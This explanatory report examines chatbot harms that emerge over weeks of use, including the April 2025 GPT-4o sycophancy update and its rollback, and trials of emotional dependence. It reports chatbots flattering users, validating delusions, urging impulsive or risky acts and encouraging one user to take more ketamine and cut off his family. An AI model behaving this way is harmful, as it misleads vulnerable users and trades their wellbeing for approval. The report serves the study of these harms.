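# Harms to chatbot users that appear only after weeks of use, and what staged release can show about them

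## What does a review before launch test, and which harms can it miss?

AI chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. People use chatbots for office work and programming, and increasingly for company and for advice on relationships or hard decisions. Before a company releases a new model to the public, it reviews the model for harmful behaviour. Most of that review examines what the model writes, so it can miss harmful changes in the people who use the model. Such changes can take weeks or months to develop.

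Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, according to press reports summarised in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), he believed that he was "trapped in a false universe" and could leave it only by detaching his mind from reality. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. His transcripts show that he came to suspect the chatbot was telling him what he wanted to hear, but he kept using it. He survived. A tester who gave the same chatbot the same office tasks on the day Torres started would very likely have found nothing to report.

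The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300 when Chandra and colleagues wrote, and they mention links to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. The count can't show how common these cases are, because the number of users it was drawn from is unknown. The links also don't establish that chatbots caused the harm, since some of these people might have fallen ill without one. Even so, the cases are serious, and they follow long use consistently enough that the delay before harm appears is a problem in its own right.

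A slow harm, as the term is used here, is one that appears or becomes measurable in a user only after weeks or months of repeated use. Its time to onset is how long a person uses the system before anyone can detect the harm, which for Torres was weeks. Whether a review could catch a slow harm depends on what the reviewers do and how long they have.

### What reviewers do

A review before launch usually combines four activities. The most common is offline evaluation, which tests the system on prepared prompts without real users. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes researchers giving a system a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, sometimes to find out what it can do and sometimes to find bad behaviour. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the prompts cover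 requests for dangerous instructions, misleading information and abusive content, among other things, and evaluators check whether the model refuses, offers a safer alternative or helps. Computers can run many of these tests in parallel. Each test covers only a single reply or a short exchange and involves no real user, so it cannot show how users change.

Expert testers also work with the model by hand. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, pairs automated tests with deeper assessments by specialists and outside researchers. A person notices things a scoring script misses, such as a slightly overeager tone. But expert testers use the model for only hours or days, know they are testing it, and in most cases are not lonely, sleepless or going through a divorce.

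Red teaming deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, through misleading instructions, role-play or repeated questioning. It can run over many turns, because a model that answers properly at first may misbehave once the user has gradually shifted the context. This makes it more like a long conversation than the other tests on prepared material. But the attacker is trying to change the model's behaviour, and nobody records how the conversation affects the person doing the testing.

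The A/B test is the only part of the review that gives the new model to ordinary users. Randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. The test could in principle detect changes in users, but to inform the launch decision it has to finish before launch, so it can last no longer than the review. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe, in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, that such tests centre on per-user measures resembling engagement, meaning how much and how willingly people use the product. A user who is becoming dependent returns more often and stays longer, so the early stage of the harm can look like an improvement on such a measure.

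Anderson and colleagues conclude that offline benchmarks and one-off preference tests, in which people pick the better of two replies, provide much information about immediate quality but little about delayed consequences such as regret, entrenched beliefs, escalating attachment and gradual over-reliance. Theirs is a position paper arguing for a change in how companies train models, but *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI where people actually use it, makes the same diagnosis for a different purpose. It attributes the psychological effects known as "AI psychosis" to cumulative patterns of interaction rather than any single output, so an evaluation that scores outputs one at a time is poorly suited to detecting them.

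Developers have begun to respond by making test conversations longer. Business Standard reports that in a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. This is an improvement, but a long conversation is not the same as a long period of use. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user who mentions signs of mental distress ten times. If all ten mentions come in one conversation, the user may be curious or exploring the subject, but if they come once a week for ten weeks, they may point to something much more dangerous. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so a test that counts turns or words cannot distinguish them.

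### How long they have

The review window is the time between a model being ready for testing and its public release. The best-known report on its length appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025 and concerned OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relays the report that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and quotes a current tester calling the new pace reckless. The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). All three articles repeat the same report from unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence.

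There is firmer evidence about the access given to evaluators outside the companies. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed published evaluation reports and found that access ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers report that outsiders still generally get days rather than weeks. More time would let evaluators design their own tests, repeat them and correct faults, but it would take up the developer's staff time and could disrupt the release schedule. These evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and evaluators with only five days to do that are unlikely to also test for effects on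 loneliness.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the nearest thing to an official standard. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Evaluation teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, as appropriate to the risk and the method. The text gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, though people often cite it as a fixed minimum. Independent outside evaluators must have adequate time on the same terms, but a developer may do without them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

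If a developer honours the 20 days in full, testers have four calendar weeks. Among the controlled studies of chatbot users that Mitchell and colleagues list, the shorter ones followed people for three or four weeks and one ran for twelve. A four-week study would fill the window, leaving no time to recruit participants or analyse the results, and a twelve-week study would take three times as long as the window allows. Changes to the model during testing would make the problem worse. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the work to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing. After each fix, strictly speaking, nobody has yet used the version that the company will release.

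Some proposals from the autumn of 2026 would lengthen testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the last saved version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies from much earlier in development, with the access of an employee. It is preparing to offer that service, so it has an interest in the outcome. annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes a fixed wait before a company may use a new model even internally. The wait would start at ten calendar days and perhaps rise to 90, partly because some problems are hard to bring out quickly.

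Both proposals respond to dangers from the model itself, such as an AI agent that escapes its test environment, and the extra weeks may help with those. They would do much less to reveal slow harms, because time to onset is counted from the day a person starts using the model. Unless ordinary people use the model during its 90 days with an auditor, no one can observe whether it causes dependence.

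### Why a review misses a harm

A review before launch can miss a harm because the harm takes time to develop, because it is rare, or because no test checks for it. These failures look the same from outside, since the trouble appears after launch in each case, but they call for different remedies.

A larger test can find rarer harms. If a harm affects one user in ten thousand, a test with a thousand people will most likely contain no case of it, however carefully the testers watch. A test with ten or a hundred times as many people would probably contain at least one. Detecting the harm takes even more people if it also occurs among those who do not use chatbots, but the limit is still how many people a company can enrol.

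A review can miss a harm because no one tests for it, and adding a test can fix that. The European code, for example, specifies four systemic risks that every signatory has to consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to the harms discussed here, and the code even mentions influence over many turns of conversation. But it defines the risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A chatbot that agrees with one lonely accountant until he leaves his family fits that definition badly. Developers may identify further risks themselves, but an evaluator who works through the four could use all 20 days without testing for harm like his. The overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025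 is also largely a case of a missing test.

Adding staff, computing power or testers cannot shorten the time a harm takes to appear. A company can run a thousand test conversations at once or recruit a thousand people for a week, but if a harm begins in the sixth week of use, a one-week study can show at most its early signs.

This line may be too firm, because calendar time is partly a stand-in for the amount of use, and harms may appear sooner with heavy use. Anderson and colleagues cite the reported case of a man whose sleep, eating and grip on reality deteriorated over days of continuous conversation. A trial could in theory ask participants to use a chatbot all day, but an ethical study cannot push volunteers towards a breakdown to see how long it takes, and a habit that forms over ordinary evenings may not form the same way under instruction.

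A review before launch can catch a harm that takes weeks to appear if it can detect the cause. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and affirm the user whether or not that is warranted, shows in individual replies, so reviewers can measure it without following users for months. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models respond sycophantically between 50 and 70 per cent of the time. Testing for such traits gives a short review its best chance against slow harms, but reviewers have to know which trait leads to which harm, and how much of the trait is too much. That knowledge comes from following people over weeks, and before a new model launches, those people can only be users of an earlier one. Simulated users, with a second model playing the person, may replace some of this research.

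In most real cases, a review before launch would miss the harm for more than one reason. Torres changed over weeks, few users change in that way, and tests for dangerous instructions would not have measured the change. A company could have fixed the last two problems with a larger trial and a better questionnaire, but the trial would still have had to run for weeks.

### Which harms are slow

Mitchell and colleagues at Google, Cornell and Stanford give the fullest classification so far of longitudinal effects, which they define as effects that emerge or strengthen as the period of interaction grows. They sort ten such effects into four groups.

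| Group | Effect on the user | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Human-like attachment to the chatbot | The bond strengthens as the chatbot draws on past conversations |
| Socio-affective | Emotional reliance that displaces human relationships | It surfaces only under sustained use, as social habits shift |
| Cognitive | Loss of skills after handing over reasoning and memory | Skills fade through lack of practice, which no single session shows |
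| Cognitive | Over-reliance and misplaced trust | Judgement of the chatbot's competence drifts as use becomes habit |
| Epistemic | Reinforcement of delusions | Risk grows with accumulated conversation; models handle the same content safely in brief exchanges |
| Epistemic | Convergence of political or moral views | Tiny shifts add up over many sessions |
| Epistemic | Persuasion spread across sessions | Each session holds too little of it for a detector to notice |
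| Epistemic | Drift in values and goals | It becomes visible only over a stretch of a person's life |
| Clinical | New or worsening mental-health problems | Onset and escalation show only along a trajectory |
| Clinical | Compulsive use | Frequency and intensity climb over time |

The classification rests on other people's studies, which vary widely in strength. Some of the evidence for loss of skill comes from research on satellite navigation. The researchers also don't estimate how many weeks any effect takes, so the table supports the claim that these harms are slow but doesn't show how slow.

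The harms in the right-hand column also take time to appear for two different reasons. Skills fade and trust drifts inside a person, and testers can't speed up either process. Delusions grow more likely partly because the conversation itself has become long, and a tester can give a model a long conversation in an afternoon. A review before launch can therefore reproduce some of the conditions that seem to require weeks of use, if it includes long conversations.

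Three effects matter most in judging what a staged release, in which a company makes a model available to successively larger groups, can show. The first is emotional dependence, in which a user relies on a chatbot for emotional needs and is distressed when it is unavailable. The second is the effect on people of sycophancy, the model's constant agreement with them. Sycophancy has no row in the table because it is a trait of the model that contributes to several of the listed effects. The third is the delusional spiral, in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief over a run of exchanges until the user holds it with great confidence, as Torres did. Researchers have run controlled trials lasting three weeks or more on dependence and on sycophancy. The evidence on delusions in real users consists mainly of case reports and chat logs, and the reported deaths are among the delusion cases.

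## Why did OpenAI release and then withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025?

The best-documented case of a review that missed sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

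In the fuller post, OpenAI wrote that the updated model not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which it linked to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that the chatbot wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

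Both posts are OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it published very little data with them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. Its account matches OpenAI's on the order of events but differs on how clearly staff had seen the problem before launch.

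### What changed in training

To update a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI further trains a language model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Different signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on what each signal measures and how much weight it gets.

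The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the ratings can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

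A signal can lose influence even if its own scores stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives a candid reply 10 points and a flattering reply 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 80 per cent of the total and the thumbs signal for the rest, the candid reply scores 9 and the flattering reply 6.6. At 40 per cent, the candid reply scores 7 and the flattering reply 7.8.

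OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding, that teams examining the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

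### What the review showed

Offline evaluations of the updated model generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some experts who tested it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not told testers to look for sycophancy specifically, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

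No test in the deployment process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI researchers were also studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

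Even so, a sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but it used those results more to track overall progress than to hold back a model. Unless the company had changed that practice, it could have treated a poor sycophancy score the same way.

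Managers therefore had to choose between good test results and the unfavourable impression of experienced testers. They launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and OpenAI later said that this was the wrong decision. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake in the episode was giving evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the testers' judgement.

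Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B testing, people preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and more of them returned every day. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

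This part of the account comes largely from unnamed employees. If they are right, staff had identified the fault before launch, whereas OpenAI's post mentions only an unease that testers struggled to define. The failure would then be due less to the lack of a test and more to the weight managers gave to user approval. The figure for daily return is also the kind of engagement measure that can rise because users are growing dependent, which can be misread as success.

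### From rollout to rollback

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality". In that day's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI said subtle changes had made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes.

Complaints came almost at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". The Decoder reported that Altman soon conceded the model "glazes too much", slang for heavy flattery. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) dates that first report to 26 April, so the fault was public knowledge a day after full release.

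OpenAI spent two days monitoring early usage, user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with each conversation. In a comparison that Willison published, the old prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the old wording as the cause, although it had looked like an obvious one.

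OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o on Monday 28 April. The rollback took around 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Most users therefore had the updated model for about four days.

### Was the review too short?

The flattery was common enough that users with no special expertise ran into it within about a day, so OpenAI did not need a much larger trial to find examples.

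The length of the review was not the main problem either, because the fault showed in single replies and some testers had sensed it before launch. The A/B test looked at ratings, preferences between pairs of responses and patterns of use, and all three apparently favoured the new version. Another month of the same test would probably have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the complaints came from OpenAI's "most vocal users", so average approval may have stayed high after release even though a minority of users noticed a serious fault.

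OpenAI failed mainly because it had no test for sycophancy and gave user approval more weight than its own testers' judgment. It could have fixed both problems within the existing review window by adding the test and agreeing beforehand that a bad result would stop the launch.

OpenAI's first post complicates this explanation. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A thumbs-up usually records a user's reaction to one reply soon after reading it. Praise that pleases a user on the first day may annoy them by the tenth or encourage a decision they regret a month later, and the original rating would capture neither effect.

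So time mattered, but mainly in training, where OpenAI rewarded the model using a signal that could not capture delayed effects. A longer review would not have fixed the signal, but it might have revealed some of the consequences if OpenAI had also measured something other than approval, such as whether people later regretted taking the chatbot's advice. The 2 May post does not repeat the remark about short-term feedback and focuses instead on missing evaluations and the testers' warnings.

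OpenAI also had some evidence about longer use before the update. In March 2025, it and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though that alone does not show that heavy use caused them. The research gave safety researchers the idea of nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The idea lapsed for months, until there were reports of severe effects on some users.

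### What the rollback restored

The rollback removed a fault that users could see, but it didn't show that the restored version was safe over weeks of use. OpenAI described that version's behaviour as "more balanced", which compares it only with the withdrawn update.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March known as GG, because restoring an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. They count GG among the versions that Altman had criticised. On 27 April he wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, in a post quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). eWeek also traced the problem to the 27 March update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names the November 2024 version as the one restored, but OpenAI's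 phrase, "the previous GPT‑4o version", fits March better, since the release notes list updates in January and March 2025.

Later measurements by OpenAI suggest that GPT-4o was still far more sycophantic after the rollback than its successor. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's public report on how it tested GPT-5, came out that August and compares the new default model with the most recent GPT-4o. On an offline test where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new model 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less prevalent with the new model among free users and 75 per cent less among paying users. These measurements don't establish how much sycophancy is enough to harm someone.

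An A/B test would have been poorly suited to detecting this in April. If the old and new versions both flatter users, the test measures only the difference between them.

The episode also provides almost no evidence about slow harms from the withdrawn update, because few people used it for more than four days and neither of OpenAI's posts includes any follow-up of them. Other versions of GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026, long enough for harms that take weeks to appear. Most of the chat logs that researchers have since examined from harmed users involve GPT-4o. Some warnings came before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

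### Which reforms OpenAI carried out

In the post of 2 May, OpenAI promised six changes to its process:

- treating behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- adding, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and give feedback before launch;
- giving more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing;
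- improving offline evaluations and A/B experiments;
- testing more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announcing even subtle updates and explaining their known limitations.

OpenAI's clearest progress has been in testing. For GPT-5, it measured sycophancy both offline and in A/B tests, and used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. It acknowledged then that its evaluations of emotional dependency still needed work, partly because such cases seemed uncommon. In October 2025 it created new evaluation sets alongside an update meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in early 2026, it introduced simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm that develop in response to what the model writes.

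Public reporting on sycophancy has been less consistent. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card of 6 August for new default models in ChatGPT, lists the simulated conversations in its contents but has no heading there for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but readers of the card could not make the comparison that was possible for GPT-5.

OpenAI has also published evaluations that cover every part of the Model Spec concerned with text conversations. It calls the result a "low-resolution view" because the evaluations use few prompts for so broad a document. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, by the research organisation GovAI, points out that outsiders cannot always tell whether a behaviour in the Model Spec has a corresponding test. It also warns that evaluations can miss how models behave in extremely long chats.

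OpenAI has partly kept its promise to communicate better. Its release notes now cover changes as small as a March 2026 update that cut teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI listed known limitations for a voice update in June 2025, but it listed none in its entries for changes to conversational style between January and May 2026. It reduced one model's thinking time on 10 January 2026 but didn't note the change until an entry dated 4 February.

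The alpha phase is harder to trace. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT‑5.5 System Card* (2026). That resembles the promised phase, but partners trying a model for their own purposes differ from ordinary users who volunteer to report on its personality. Outsiders would learn how much weight OpenAI now gives hands-on testers mainly if it described a launch that testers had stopped.

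OpenAI's most important promise is to block launches, and its record on that is mixed. It does now hold models back over some kinds of behaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced blocking evaluations that the model had to go through before staff could use it internally. These evaluations followed a security incident and test whether an AI agent stays within its authorised limits, so they do not show what OpenAI would do about a model that was merely too agreeable. Commercial pressure to keep users also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5 per cent more daily active users by the end of the year.

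The August 2026 launch tested the promise more directly. In the simulated self-harm conversations, 90.1 per cent of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol complied with OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7 per cent for the model it was replacing, a decline the company judged statistically significant. Online experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

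There are reasons not to call this a broken promise. The simulations are designed to be difficult, the new model still scored higher than versions from earlier in the year, and OpenAI disclosed the result. The online experiments also measured undesirable responses, which is a better test than the user approval OpenAI relied on in April 2025. But when an offline warning conflicted with reassuring results from live users, OpenAI again relied on the live results. It did not say how long the experiments ran, so readers cannot judge whether they lasted long enough to detect changes in participants.

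## How does emotional dependence on a chatbot develop over weeks and months?

Several teams have looked for emotional dependence by following the same chatbot users for three to five weeks in controlled trials, and a few have surveyed users again after about a year. The trials are better evidence about causes because researchers randomly assigned some of what each participant did. The year-long studies give serious dependence more time to form, but their participants mostly chose whether and how to use a chatbot.

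### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In March 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a trial and an analysis of how people were already using ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which had 981 participants and lasted four weeks. The researchers asked each person to spend at least five minutes a day on assigned tasks, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*.

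The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version of ChatGPT that answered in text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and to conversations that were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They compared the groups on loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about 11 per person per day.

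The first and revised versions of the paper differ on the effects of these assigned conditions. In the first, at low levels of use, voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank as use increased. Personal conversations slightly raised loneliness but were associated with lower dependence than open-ended ones. In the revised version, the researchers found no significant effect of any assigned condition, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also reported more dependence and problematic use. Fortune (2025) had mainly reported a link between frequent use and loneliness, which remained in the revised results.

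Participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot, so the link between heavy use and loneliness does not show that heavy use made anyone lonelier. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to the chatbot for an hour every night and feel lonelier at the end of the month because of the break-up. Measuring loneliness at the start does not account for this, because the break-up came later. Loneliness and heavy use may also each increase the other. To separate these explanations, Fang and colleagues would have had to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

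The trial also had no group that didn't use a chatbot. In the first version, the researchers reported that participants were less lonely on average after the four weeks than before. ChatGPT may have helped, but so may the routine of taking part in a study, and some people who join a study at a lonely moment would have felt better a month later anyway.

The second part of the research covered far more people in less depth. OpenAI ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, according to Fortune. Gizmodo reports that the researchers also tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months and surveyed 4,076 users. The resulting paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), reports that most users in the sample treated ChatGPT neutrally or as a tool for tasks. Emotional conversations were common only among a small group of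 very heavy users. According to AI Frontiers, these "power users" had about four times as many messages as a comparison group.

In both the usage data and the trial, people in roughly the top tenth for use showed more signs of dependence and felt they socialised less. Both analyses compare people who chose different amounts of use, so neither can show whether heavy use caused these differences. The finding about who has emotional conversations is useful whatever the cause. If the problems are mostly in a small group, an average across all users will hardly change when that group gets worse.

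### Setting a model's warmth by degrees

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by a team from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team varied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour in a chatbot and held the amount of use roughly constant. This behaviour includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user. Below, a "warm" model has more of this behaviour and a "cool" one has less.

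The researchers used a steering vector to set the warmth precisely. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers add a steering vector, which is another list of numbers, to the activations while the model is writing to push its replies towards a particular trait. Multiplying the vector by a number, λ, changes the strength of the push, and a negative λ reverses it.

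Kirk and colleagues trained a vector for warmth and applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to make five versions ranging from λ = −1 (the most formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (the warmest). Researchers can also make a model friendlier with a written instruction, but that is harder to adjust by degrees, and users can override it during a conversation. In a preliminary check with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with λ and the replies remained coherent.

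In the main trial, 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK census, each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The version, the topic (personal matters or UK policy debates), and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations were all assigned at random. Participants rated the model after each conversation, answered questions about attachment every week, and completed standard mental-health and loneliness questionnaires at the start and end. About 89 per cent finished.

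Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers but were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so comparisons between a month of use and one session are less reliable than comparisons between versions of the model.

### Liking and wanting

The trial tested an idea that psychologists use to explain addiction. "Liking" is the pleasure a person takes in an experience, and "wanting" is the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can keep wanting something they like less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the model. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad participants felt when conversations ended. They also asked how much participants intended to seek AI companionship in future.

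The table gives the average gap between the warm and cool versions on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cool | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | Stable |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
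| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

Over the month, warm models became slightly less engaging with each session and cool models slightly more so, which narrowed the gap in appeal between them. A comparison on the first day would therefore have exaggerated how much people would prefer the warm model later. The same problem could affect A/B tests that last only a few days.

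Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and by a further 0.6 for each whole step in λ, while appeal fell. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. This makes the result harder to interpret, because sadness about an approaching end differs from sadness that builds up week by week. But distress at losing access is part of emotional dependence, and these participants first faced that loss in the last week.

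Growing attachment is not a bad sign in itself, since human friends also grow closer even as the novelty wears off. But friends normally come to understand each other better, while these participants felt less understood as the weeks went on. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created a desire for company without satisfying it.

Because people do not always report their feelings accurately, the team also tested behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did. Their average separation distress was 66, compared with 36 for those who left without saying goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of use as after one session, so politeness alone is unlikely to explain the goodbyes. However, people with warm models did not say goodbye significantly more often than people with cool ones.

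Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting of the model rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45 per cent of people and both fell in 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible early sign of dependence. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cool one, about one more fell into this group. When the warm model also discussed personal matters, there was one more for every 11 people.

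The grouping is based on trends in a few ratings and isn't a diagnosis, and no one knows how many of the 23 per cent would develop a problem. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. They also compared warm models with cool ones, which most people do not use, so making a chatbot slightly warmer should have a smaller effect.

The month of conversations did little to improve participants' health. Warm models lifted mood just after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cool ones, but this advantage shrank over time. By the end, warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The trial was large enough that any average effect is unlikely to exceed about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with how much people ordinarily differ from one another.

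Participants who discussed personal matters finished with slightly lower emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the personal group was no worse off and the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal group missed out on a benefit rather than suffering direct harm. That is plausible, but it relies on a comparison between studies, and participants were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

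In this trial, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations mostly had no effect on attachment, although participants could easily tell whether their model had it. This was surprising because Mitchell and colleagues, in their classification of slow effects, attribute growing attachment partly to the chatbot's use of past exchanges. Warm models seemed more personal even to people whose model had no memory, so warmth may create much of the impression that a chatbot knows its user.

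### How much warmth had the greatest effect?

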